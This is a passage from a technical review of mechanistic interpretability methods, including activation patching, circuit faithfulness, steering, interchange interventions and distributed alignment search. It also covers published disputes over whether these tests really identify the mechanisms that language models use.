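If the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, 0 in the corrupt run and 1.5 after patching a component, the patch has restored half of the behaviour. Lan and colleagues warn that a different corrupt prompt can change the result, and that measuring probabilities instead of logits can change which components rank highest. They recommend repeating the test with several sets of prompts.

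Researchers can also patch a whole circuit, or everything outside it. Miller and colleagues list four combinations.

| Run | Activations copied in | Where | Expected result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Corrupt | Circuit | The behaviour disappears |
| Corrupt | Clean | Circuit | The behaviour returns |
| Clean | Corrupt | Everything else | The behaviour survives |
| Corrupt | Clean | Everything else | The behaviour stays absent |

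Restoring the circuit in a corrupt run and corrupting everything else in a clean run both test sufficiency, but they can give different results. In the corrupt run, the restored signal can leave the circuit and travel through other components. Corrupting everything else blocks those routes, so it is the stricter test of whether the circuit can perform the task alone.

### The IOI circuit's faithfulness score

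Faithfulness measures how much of the full model's behaviour survives when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. For the IOI task, the normalised score is

faithfulness = 100% × (F_correct − F_incorrect) / (M_correct − M_incorrect)

where M is the full model's score for a name and F is the score with only the circuit intact. A score of 100% means that the circuit favours the right name as strongly as the full model does. A negative score means that it favours the wrong one.

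Wang and colleagues measured a logit difference of 3.56 in the full model. Their circuit came within 0.46 of it, which gives the original faithfulness figure of 87%.

That figure doesn't establish that the circuit is complete. A smaller version, without the backup heads and the heads that lower the right name's logit, came even closer, within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. The results stayed similar when the heads were chosen at random or by type. But when the researchers searched for the combinations that produced the largest gap, the results differed by up to 3.09, nearly all of the original logit difference.

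The 87% also depends on the details of the test. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation on whole heads and left each circuit head intact only at the token positions where it had a role in their explanation. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit fixed and varied these details.

| Change to the procedure | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between heads instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
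| Use resample instead of mean ablation | Lower |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Calculate the mean from more sentences | Higher |
| Test sentences that mention the right name second instead of first | Higher |
| Average the percentages of individual prompts | Substantially higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Ablating connections at the specified token positions, which matches the explanation of Wang and colleagues most closely, gave a median score well over 100%. The isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did, so the ablation must have removed something that normally weakens that preference.

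The score depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the logit difference on two prompts is 4 and 0.5 in the full model, and 3 and 1 in the circuit. Dividing the averages gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which hides the variation between prompts, so the circuit may match the model on average but not on many individual prompts. In Miller and colleagues' tests, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

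Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 3* puts the circuit's recovery under resample ablation below 50% and attributes this to Miller and colleagues, who report only that resample ablation scored systematically lower than mean ablation. No single corrected figure could replace the 87%, because the other choices matter so much. Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation method partly defines the task. Zero ablation is appropriate if the claim covers how the model decides to output a name at all, but mean ablation is better if it covers only how the model chooses between names. The 87% is a legitimate answer to the narrower question, but it means little unless the ablation method is reported with it.

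Later work has found similar problems in automatically discovered circuits. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) counted how many connections an IOI circuit needs to reach a given faithfulness. In a normally trained model, 1,000 connections were enough for 85% faithfulness, 4,000 for 90% and 16,000 for 95%. The apparent size of the mechanism therefore depends on the threshold the researcher picks.

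*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) evaluated circuits that algorithms had found, each containing 5% of GPT-2's connections. One algorithm's circuit for sentences that mention the right name first had a faithfulness of −12% on sentences of that kind, and its circuit for passive sentences had a faithfulness of −52% on passive sentences. An algorithm can therefore return a circuit that does not perform the task it was found on. These results do not count against the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified by hand.

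### Steering as a limited test of sufficiency

Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activations at some layer:

h′ = h + αv

If the behaviour appears, adding v was sufficient to produce it in that setting. This doesn't show that the model normally produces the behaviour through v. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random autoencoders edited behaviour about as well as trained ones, so a steering result needs a comparison with random directions of the same length. A large α can also push activations beyond their natural range. Ahmad and colleagues found that their straight-line law no longer held once λ passed −1, so the effect of very strong steering may be weak evidence of how the model ordinarily works.

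In Quirke's experiments, the effect of steering depended heavily on the prompt, because the added direction could supply a missing instruction but not override an explicit one. Quirke calculated this average direction, known as a function vector, from worked examples of a task and added it to prompts that did not specify the task. This raised Qwen's success rate on comparison tasks from 26.7% to 80%. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, the success rate was 0% with or without the vector.

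Like Galeone and colleagues, Quirke found a direction that was easy to read but failed to steer the model. In problems of the form (a ± b) × c, the activations clearly showed whether the inner operation was addition or subtraction. Quirke added the direction that separates the two and counted how often Qwen gave the answer for the other operation. This never happened in 32 attempts each way, which puts the true rate below about 11% with 95% confidence. The result was the same for (a ± b) + c. For the multiplication form, however, the intervention barely changed the output when steering one of the two ways, so that half of the result is weaker evidence.

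Lan and colleagues add that steering may work less well on inputs unlike those used to find the direction, and recommend testing it on varied benchmarks.

### Moving a computation to another prompt

Quirke's main experiment examined whether attention heads that pass several common tests also carry a computation that works in another prompt. It used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The tasks were arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times, with factual questions as a control. Each model had 25 prompts per task.

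Quirke arranged the evidence as a ladder with four rungs:

1. Necessity: removing the heads damages the task.
2. Decodability: a linear classifier can read the task from the heads' activations.
3. Repair: restoring the heads' normal activations in the same prompt undoes the damage.
4. Transfer: moving the activations into a different prompt makes the model perform the computation they came from.

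For the first rung, Quirke zero-ablated each head at every token position, ranked the heads by selectivity, and formed sets of up to five. Three models were tested on six kinds of task, and in 13 of the 18 combinations, removing five heads damaged the target task much more than the others. In two more, it damaged the target task but also did broader harm, and in the remaining three it was not selective. For the second rung, classifiers identified the kind of task from the selected heads with 76 to 93% accuracy.

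On clock arithmetic in Qwen, removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats (units of the natural logarithm), dividing its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop on any other task was 0.486 nats. Quirke then ablated only the leading head, 0.0. Restoring its normal activations throughout the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, compared with 6% when they were restored only where the model produced the answer. For all five heads together, restoring the activations throughout the prompt repaired 72%. Head 0.0 therefore has most of its effect while the model processes the question.

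Patching gave no sign that head 0.0 carries a specific instruction to add, although these results might suggest that it determines whether the model adds or subtracts. Quirke copied the head's activations from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. But in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, the log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.338. Answers for the wrong operations and even impossible answers also became more likely. The activations had carried over a broad context from the source prompt.

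None of the heads or sets that passed the repair test then passed the transfer test.

| Model and task | Heads | Damage repaired from the prompt | Change in the source answer after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0.0 | 82% | +1.209 (control +1.338) |
| Llama, digits | 0.5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | 8.11 | 95% | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparison | 6.4 | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 102% | +0.001 |
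| Mistral, dates | Top five | 98% | −0.006 |
| Mistral, comparison | 8.1 | 95% | Broad, matched by controls |
| Mistral, comparison | Top five | 83% | Broad, matched by controls |

Small gains in log-probability are not enough to establish transfer either. Another set of directions, in Qwen's head 14.15, carried information about which item to select from an ordered list. Adding it raised the log-probability of the source answer by up to 0.222, and larger doses had larger effects. But it changed none of the answers on ten prompts where the model was already close to switching. Log-probability also moved by similar amounts in controls with the same answer but a different computation.

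Only about eight of the experiment's 15 model-task combinations (three models and five tasks, excluding the factual control) received the full transfer test. The prompts came from fixed templates, and Quirke reports no confidence intervals for most of the transfers between attention heads. The test also covered only selected heads, so other components, or many components together, might carry a computation that does transfer.

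More seriously, the transfer test may not be sensitive enough. Quirke ran positive controls, which apply the method where a transferable state should exist. The function vector passed, but only in prompts that left the task open. Quirke also trained a small transformer to add and subtract modulo 10. In one of three training runs, it formed a compact internal state that could override the operation in the prompt. Adding the corresponding direction raised the rate of the intended answer from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the best random control. The other two runs formed no such state, so they could not test the method. No positive control showed that the method can detect, in a real model, an attention head whose activations override an explicit instruction, so the failed transfers do not prove that such heads are absent.

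These results show that necessity, decodability and repair are not enough to establish that a head carries a portable computation. In the clock-arithmetic case, all three supported the claim that head 0.0 matters when Qwen processes the question, but only the same-operation control revealed that the apparent transfer of addition was not transfer. A head could still help choose the operation and fail the transfer test if its signal works only in combination with the rest of the original prompt.

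## Evidence that a model follows a proposed algorithm: interchange interventions

Quirke's transfer test checked whether inserting a head's activations into another prompt could transfer an operation. A claim about a whole algorithm can be tested more strictly, because the algorithm determines the exact output each transfer should produce. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) applies causal abstraction, the theory behind this test, to neural networks. The researcher writes the proposed algorithm as a small causal model, with a rule for computing each variable from earlier ones. An alignment then assigns each intermediate variable to a place in the network.

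An interchange intervention uses activation patching to test a prediction. The researcher runs the network on a base input but replaces the activations at one of these places with those from a source input. The researcher then makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm and checks whether the network's output matches the output the algorithm predicts.

### One swap for (a + b) + c

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that it first computes s = a + b, stores s at a certain site, and then adds c.

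1. Take the base input (2 + 3) + 4. Here s is 5 and the answer is 9.
2. Take the source input (6 + 1) + 5. Here s is 7 and the answer is 12.
3. In the algorithm, set s to 7 while processing the base input. The prediction is 7 + 4 = 11.
4. In the network, copy the site's activations from the source run into the base run and read the output.

An output of 11 supports the hypothesis. Neither input has 11 as its answer, so the network cannot have produced it by repeating either answer. Any other output counts against the hypothesis for this site and, with these numbers, also suggests what the site holds instead.

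| Output after the swap | What the site would hold | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | a + b, as predicted | 7 + 4 |
| 13 | Only a | 6 + 3 + 4 |
| 7 | Only b | 2 + 1 + 4 |
| 10 | Only c | 2 + 3 + 5 |
| 8 | b + c | 2 + 6 |
| 12 | The final answer | 12 |
| 9 | Nothing that affects the answer | 2 + 3 + 4 |

Poorly chosen inputs would make the test uninformative. If the source were (6 + 1) + 4, a site holding the final answer would also give 11. If the source were (4 + 1) + 5, s would be 5 in both runs, so the predicted output would be 9 and a site with no effect would pass.

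Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. It needs a baseline, because on a yes/no task a site with no effect scores 50% if half of the swaps should leave the answer unchanged. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) says a perfect score means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the algorithm and the network, but researchers can test only a sample of them.

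*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that matching outputs also do not show where in the network each variable is represented. A stricter version of the theory, constructive abstraction, therefore requires each variable to have a part of the network that it shares with no other variable.

### Learning where a variable lies

Individual neurons often fail this requirement even when the hypothesis is right. Geiger and colleagues show this with a tiny network that computes "p and q", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20°:

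h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, and its answers are always correct. Suppose a researcher assumes that h₁ holds p. The base input has p false and q true, so its activations are (−0.34, 0.94). The source input has both true, so its activations are (0.60, 1.28). Copying h₁ from the source into the base makes the sum 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network answers "false", whereas the algorithm answers "true" when p is set to true. But if the researcher rotates the axes back by 20°, the first coordinate is exactly p, the second is exactly q, and every swap gives the same answer as the algorithm.

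Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation:

1. Run the network on a base and a source input and record the activations at the chosen site.
2. Multiply both by a rotation matrix R.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base activations with those of the source.
4. Rotate back and let the rest of the network run.
5. Adjust R by gradient descent so that the output moves towards the algorithm's prediction, and repeat with many pairs. The network's own weights stay fixed.

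When k is 1, the swap takes place along a single direction v of unit length:

h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

Standard DAS leaves the choice of k to the researcher. A later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), called Boundless DAS, learns that too.

Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether (w = x) = (y = z), that is, whether two pairs are both equal or both unequal. DAS found an alignment with 100% IIA for an algorithm that computes w = x and y = z separately. DAS also reached 100% IIA on a language task, with a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But further analysis showed that the representation of this variable split into two parts, each identifying one of the words. Swapping both words has the same effect as swapping the relation between them, so the perfect score did not show that the network had computed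 the relation at that site. The equality representations did not split this way.

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) nevertheless takes a high IIA to mean that the network faithfully implements the proposed algorithm. Most disputes about the method concern this inference.

### Resampling what should not matter

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests the opposite prediction. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as testing a hypothesis through resampling that should preserve the behaviour. In the addition example, the researcher could replace the activations at the site for s with those from (1 + 4) + 8, because s is 5 there too. The researcher would also replace all activations that are irrelevant under the hypothesis with activations from randomly chosen inputs. The network should still answer 9. If it doesn't,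 either the site carries something besides s that affects the answer, or the hypothesis leaves out a relevant part of the network.

An interchange intervention can miss such an omission because it leaves the rest of the network intact. If researchers classify very little as irrelevant in their hypothesis, causal scrubbing resamples very little, so the hypothesis can pass without explaining much.

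### A patch through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap along a direction can produce the predicted output through a pathway that the network does not normally use. Their example is a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden activations are (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first activation varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the signal. Now take x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, and patch along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The source and base differ by 4/√2 along v, so

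h′ = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the right answer for the source, although h₃ still holds 1. The difference in h₁, which the network ignores, has pushed h₂ away from zero. The same happens for every pair of inputs, so this direction would have an IIA of 100%.

To find the effect in a real model, Makelov and colleagues used the IOI task in GPT-2 small and looked for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. They searched the feed-forward (MLP) layer of layer 8 and the residual stream after layer 8. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution to the task from this MLP layer. It has 3,072 hidden neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues patched along the direction they found in each place, then removed the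 part of it that has no effect on the output of the next set of weights, and patched again.

| Patched activations | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
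| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A reduction above 100% means that the model on average came to prefer the other name. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect, while the MLP direction lost about 70%. Another warning sign, in the first two rows, is that patching the whole MLP layer did not move the answer towards the other name at all, even though it also patches the learned direction.

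Makelov and colleagues found the same effect with facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They think this explains why others could edit a fact by changing a layer that did not seem to store it.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations vary in whatever directions the earlier layers produce, and there is no reason to expect these to exclude directions that have no effect on later layers. A correct direction can therefore have a component with no such effect. In the copying network, they removed this component from h₃, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider correct. Patching with the remaining vector, (0, 0.4, 0.2), moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the test would reject the correct direction.

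The figure of 1.8 holds only if the shortened vector is not rescaled. The patching formula requires a unit vector, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to unit length moves the output all the way to 5. But the illusory direction also gives 5 when treated the same way, because this network's output depends on only one direction. The test therefore doesn't distinguish the two directions here, and the objection still holds in a weaker form. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the copying network depend on the choice of axes, since rotating the hidden layer would make the illusory direction the faithful one.

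Wu and colleagues also deny that the MLP direction was a success. It flipped 4.2% of the answers in a model that gets 91.6% of them right, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. Their own search produced similar numbers, with an IIA of 4% in the MLP layer and 70% in the residual stream. The logit difference can also drop sharply without changing the answer. For example, it roughly halves if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had chosen this measure because several components often share a signal, so three components that each remove half of the difference would together flip the answer.

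Finally, Wu and colleagues object that the experiment on facts fitted each direction to a single pair. Many directions could make a model return the source's answer for one pair. They recommend fitting each direction on many examples and testing it on others.

So the two groups mostly agree about the GPT-2 numbers. Requiring a high IIA would have excluded the MLP direction, so the reply is a good argument against relying on partial shifts in logits. The reply does not address a dormant pathway strong enough to flip the answer, like the one in the copying network.

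### Flexible maps fit any algorithm

DAS assumes that a rotation is enough to expose the algorithm's variables. If a network encodes them in a more complicated way, the researcher needs a more flexible map φ from activations to variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can empty the test of content. If φ may be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task passes on any network that solves the task, under four further conditions:

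- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
- Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network's neurons can be grouped to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

Roughly, this works because a swap mixes coordinates from two inputs, and the mixture usually matches no real input. The researcher can therefore choose a φ that turns the mixture into activations that give the predicted output. In the addition example, φ could turn the mixture of (2 + 3) + 4 and (6 + 1) + 5 into the activations for some other sum that equals 11, so the swap would succeed even if the network never computed a + b.

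Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps, using a reversible neural network as φ. For the IOI task, the proposed algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. They tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and obtained near-perfect IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. They could also align the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task. The theorem does not cover these cases, because it assumes that the network solves the task. In a small, untrained network for the equality task, the most flexible map reached over 80% IIA.

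Three restrictions made the test at least partly informative again. The first allows only linear maps. On Pythia-410M, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy and was nearly perfect only at the end. In the equality network, the variables also became harder to isolate in the third layer with linear maps, a pattern that disappeared with flexible maps. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that even they can learn part of the task.

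The second restriction is to test on new material. The flexible map failed when the test sentences contained names absent from training. The third is to run the same search on an untrained network and discount whatever it achieves there.

How flexible a map should be is still an open question. A linear map will miss a variable that the network encodes nonlinearly, while a flexible map may appear to find a variable that the network doesn't encode. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and suggest choosing case by case. Flexible probes have the same problem, which Hewitt and Liang tried to control for with random labels.

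*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) gives a careful response. It restricts the map to a linear subspace, measures how well random subspaces do, and counts only the margin above those baselines. It also tests predictions that were not used to fit the map, such as that the same subspace should work on a different type of case.

### Linear maps can join unrelated directions

Requiring the map to be linear gives less protection than it seemed to. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider a model with two unrelated directions. One separates inputs by some property, and pushing activations along the other changes some output. A linear map can join the two directions, so that swapping the property changes the output even though the model never connects them. They call the result a parasite feature. They proved that an invertible linear map of this kind exists whenever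 the inputs are separated clearly enough, and that a similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

To demonstrate this, they invented a grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the woman next to the counter are"). There is no reason to expect Pythia-1B to follow this rule, yet they found a map under which swapping the subject's gender switched the verb between singular and plural. The map was a rotation followed by a linear map on only two coordinates. Rotations alone had a less consistent effect.

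The second case matters more, because nobody would seriously propose that rule. A benchmark had suggested that Llama-3.1-8B might use a variable for carrying the one in two-digit addition. If it does, replacing the variable's value in 27 + 64 = 91 with its value from 18 + 11 = 29, which has no carry, should change the answer to 81. Rotations could not align this variable, but the slightly more flexible map could. A researcher who looked only at the accuracy of the swaps might have concluded that they had found the carry variable.

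Other results count against that conclusion. Deleting the two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that self-repair could hide some damage. But a map of the same kind could also use the carry signal to shift answers by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would not do.

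They also moved prompts to points across the two-dimensional plane and recorded how the output changed. For a genuine feature, whether the subject is singular or plural, singular prompts already lay in the region that produces singular verbs and plural prompts in the region that produces plural verbs. For the parasite features, the two groups of prompts lay side by side in a neutral region, and the direction that separated them was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output.

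These results don't rule out a carry variable in Llama, since the model could encode one nonlinearly. They do weaken Wu and colleagues' defence, because a parasite feature doesn't need directions that later layers ignore, and both of its directions can be active in normal use. Matching an algorithm under swaps is therefore necessary, but not sufficient, to show that a model follows it. Sun and Toneva, whose Congruity score compares models without proposing an algorithm, take the same view.

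### Checking the intermediate steps

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) raises a different objection to IIA and causal scrubbing. Both compare outputs, so neither directly checks that the intermediate values agree. The paper's alternative splits the network and the proposed algorithm into the same number of stages. It also requires a function α that maps activations to the algorithm's symbols and a function γ that maps symbols back to activations. An interpretation is valid with error ε if it meets each of four axioms on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs.

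| Axiom | What the researcher does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | Runs the first i stages of both | The symbols agree |
| Component equivalence | Reads the symbols before stage i and applies the algorithm's stage i to them | The result agrees with the symbols after the network's stage i |
| Prefix replaceability | Replaces the network's first i stages with the algorithm's | The output stays the same |
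| Component replaceability | Replaces only the network's stage i | The output stays the same |

In the addition example, an interpretation would violate prefix equivalence on (2 + 3) + 4 if α assigned s the value 6, even if the network then output 9.

Testing each stage separately is not enough because errors can accumulate. If each of 20 stages is wrong on 5% of inputs, the errors could together cover every input, so the separate tests would guarantee nothing about the whole. The tests are easy to run. The researcher counts violations on a set of inputs, which need no labels, and calculates a confidence interval for ε.

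Palumbo and colleagues report that a known analysis of modular addition and their new analysis of a two-layer transformer both satisfy the axioms. The transformer decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five true-or-false variables can be satisfied, and is right 99.76% of the time. According to their interpretation, it first parses the formula into clauses and then checks the possible assignments of the variables, of which there are at most 32.

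They regard the axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. One gap is that every replacement uses the value the algorithm computes for the same input, so no test sets a variable to a value from a different input. Suppose the network holds two copies of s but uses only one. An interpretation that matched s to the unused copy could satisfy all four axioms, because α can read s from that copy and γ can rebuild both copies from s. Swapping only the unused copy between two inputs would expose the mistake, since the network's answer would not change.

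## When an intervention does not single out one mechanism

Swapping activations between two inputs can expose mistakes that other tests miss, but it combines values that may never occur together in ordinary use. If a network responds unusually to such a combination, the experiment may reveal little about how it normally works.

### Activations that no input produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call an edited representation divergent if it lies outside the range of activations that natural inputs produce. Patching can easily cause this. Suppose a network's activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1), both on the disc's edge, gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that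 the only convex shapes that always contain the result of such a patch are boxes with sides parallel to the neurons' axes.

They then measured divergence in language models for three common methods: adding the difference between two average activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS. In all three, the edited activations differed more from natural activations than two sets of natural activations differed from each other. Divergence therefore occurs with more than one method, but these results do not establish what share of published experiments it affects.

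Divergence can be harmless. If an edit adds v to an activation h, and the next weights W satisfy Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and nothing later changes. The same is true if later layers use only the sign of a value and the edit changes it from 3 to 5. But whether divergence is harmless depends on the claim, because an edit that doesn't change the output may still change a layer in between, which matters if the claim is about that layer.

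Grant and colleagues also constructed a network in which divergence is misleading. Four activations feed three neurons, and the network answers "A" if any of the neurons fires and "B" otherwise:

n₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

n₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

n₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The experimenter tries to turn B inputs into A inputs by adding the difference between the two classes' average activations, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

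| Input | Activations | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A input | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| First B input | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Second B input | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B input, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B input, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

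The edit works both times, but on the first B input it works only through n₃, which never fires on a natural input. You could not tell this from the success rate alone. Makelov and colleagues describe a similar case, the dormant pathway.

As a safeguard, Grant and colleagues suggest moving the edited activations to the nearest mixture of natural A activations. Doing so removes the misleading effect in this network. But it moves both edited inputs to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where no neuron fires, so it also removes the effect of the second edit, which worked through a neuron that natural A inputs do use. The safeguard can therefore rule out genuine routes along with spurious ones.

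A hidden route can also have effects that the experimenter never sees. An extended version of the network includes another value that depends on the context. After the edit, the network switches to a third answer, C, when this value exceeds 0.75, whereas on natural inputs it switches only when the value exceeds 1. An experimenter who tested only contexts with low values would think the edit had no other effect.

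As a fix, Grant and colleagues propose to train DAS with an added penalty that keeps the edited activations ĥ close to a natural target h*:

loss = DAS loss + ε( ½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h*) )

The target is the average activation over real inputs that have the values the swap should produce. For example, if a swap should give (a + b) = 7 and c = 4, the target is the average over inputs such as (3 + 4) + 4 and (5 + 2) + 4.

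In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small ε reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). On artificial data, a version that penalises only the directions assigned to variables cut a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was above 99% in both cases. The resulting maps also worked better on classes not used to train them. Grant and colleagues concede that reducing divergence does not guarantee that hidden routes stay inactive, and that they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence. They recommend reporting divergence and repeating interventions in different contexts.

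### 45,543 readings of one small network

Several explanations can pass the same test even if every edited activation is natural. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues measured how often this happens in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs, a and b, is true.

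XOR can be computed as (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), or as (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a). Méloux and colleagues count 56 such formulas that a network of this depth could implement. A single neuron can also be interpreted in more than one way. For example, a neuron whose activation is a + b takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible inputs. It computes OR if values above 0.5 count as "true", and AND if only values above 1.5 do.

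"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" tried the two usual ways of finding an explanation. One is to find a circuit and then interpret it. The paper ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. It then assigned logic gates to each circuit's neurons in every way consistent with the activations, which gave an average of 536 interpretations per circuit and 45,543 in total. The other way is to start with an algorithm and use interchange interventions to find where the network implements it. Both algorithms the paper tried achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), and together they had 159 possible locations in the network.

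As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of locations for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement in one respect, because a circuit and the same circuit with an idle connection added count as two, as does one algorithm in two locations. They are too low in other respects, because the search for circuit readings considered only gates held by single neurons and, in the larger networks, only fairly sparse circuits. For an audit, the most important result is that two different algorithms achieved a perfect score, since a certificate might name either one.

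Language models may allow fewer competing explanations, because they have to use their neurons for many tasks. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, but adding more than four gates did not reduce it significantly further. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate in these experiments. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates two causes of this ambiguity that need different remedies. If the evidence is too weak to choose between explanations, researchers can restrict the kinds of explanation they allow. If the network actually contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient, researchers need more targeted interventions. Repeating the same experiment does not help in either case.

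Méloux and colleagues also consider accepting several explanations, as physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions. This is reasonable if the explanations are only meant to predict or control behaviour in the situations tested. It is riskier for a safety claim, because two algorithms that give the same results under every tested intervention may give different results under an untested one.

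### The dispute over group operations

A published dispute about another small network illustrates this ambiguity. The network's task is to combine two elements of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third. In the main example, the elements are the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements, x and y, and has to identify x ⋆ y, the single rearrangement equivalent to performing both.

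Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. One can assign a matrix ρ(x) to every rearrangement so that ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(x ⋆ y). On their account, the network stores these matrices, multiplies two of them, and gives each candidate answer z the score

tr( ρ(x) ρ(y) ρ(z)⁻¹ )

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This is greatest when z is the right answer. Scores of this form, from just two families of matrices, explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's outputs. Ablating the parts that the algorithm needs destroyed performance, while ablating the parts that it treats as noise did no harm and often helped.

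In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same task and architecture and concluded that the network works by elimination. Each neuron is associated with a set called a coset, such as the 24 rearrangements that move object 2 to position 4. The neuron's two inputs cancel if x ⋆ y belongs to the set. Otherwise, the neuron can fire and raise the scores of all answers outside the set. Enough neurons together rule out every answer except the right one. Stander, Yu and colleagues also tested their explanation with interventions, and the results did not contradict it.

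Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then repeated those interventions on a network for which the coset explanation cannot be right, and the results again supported it. Passing the interventions was therefore weak evidence for the explanation, although failing them might have refuted it.

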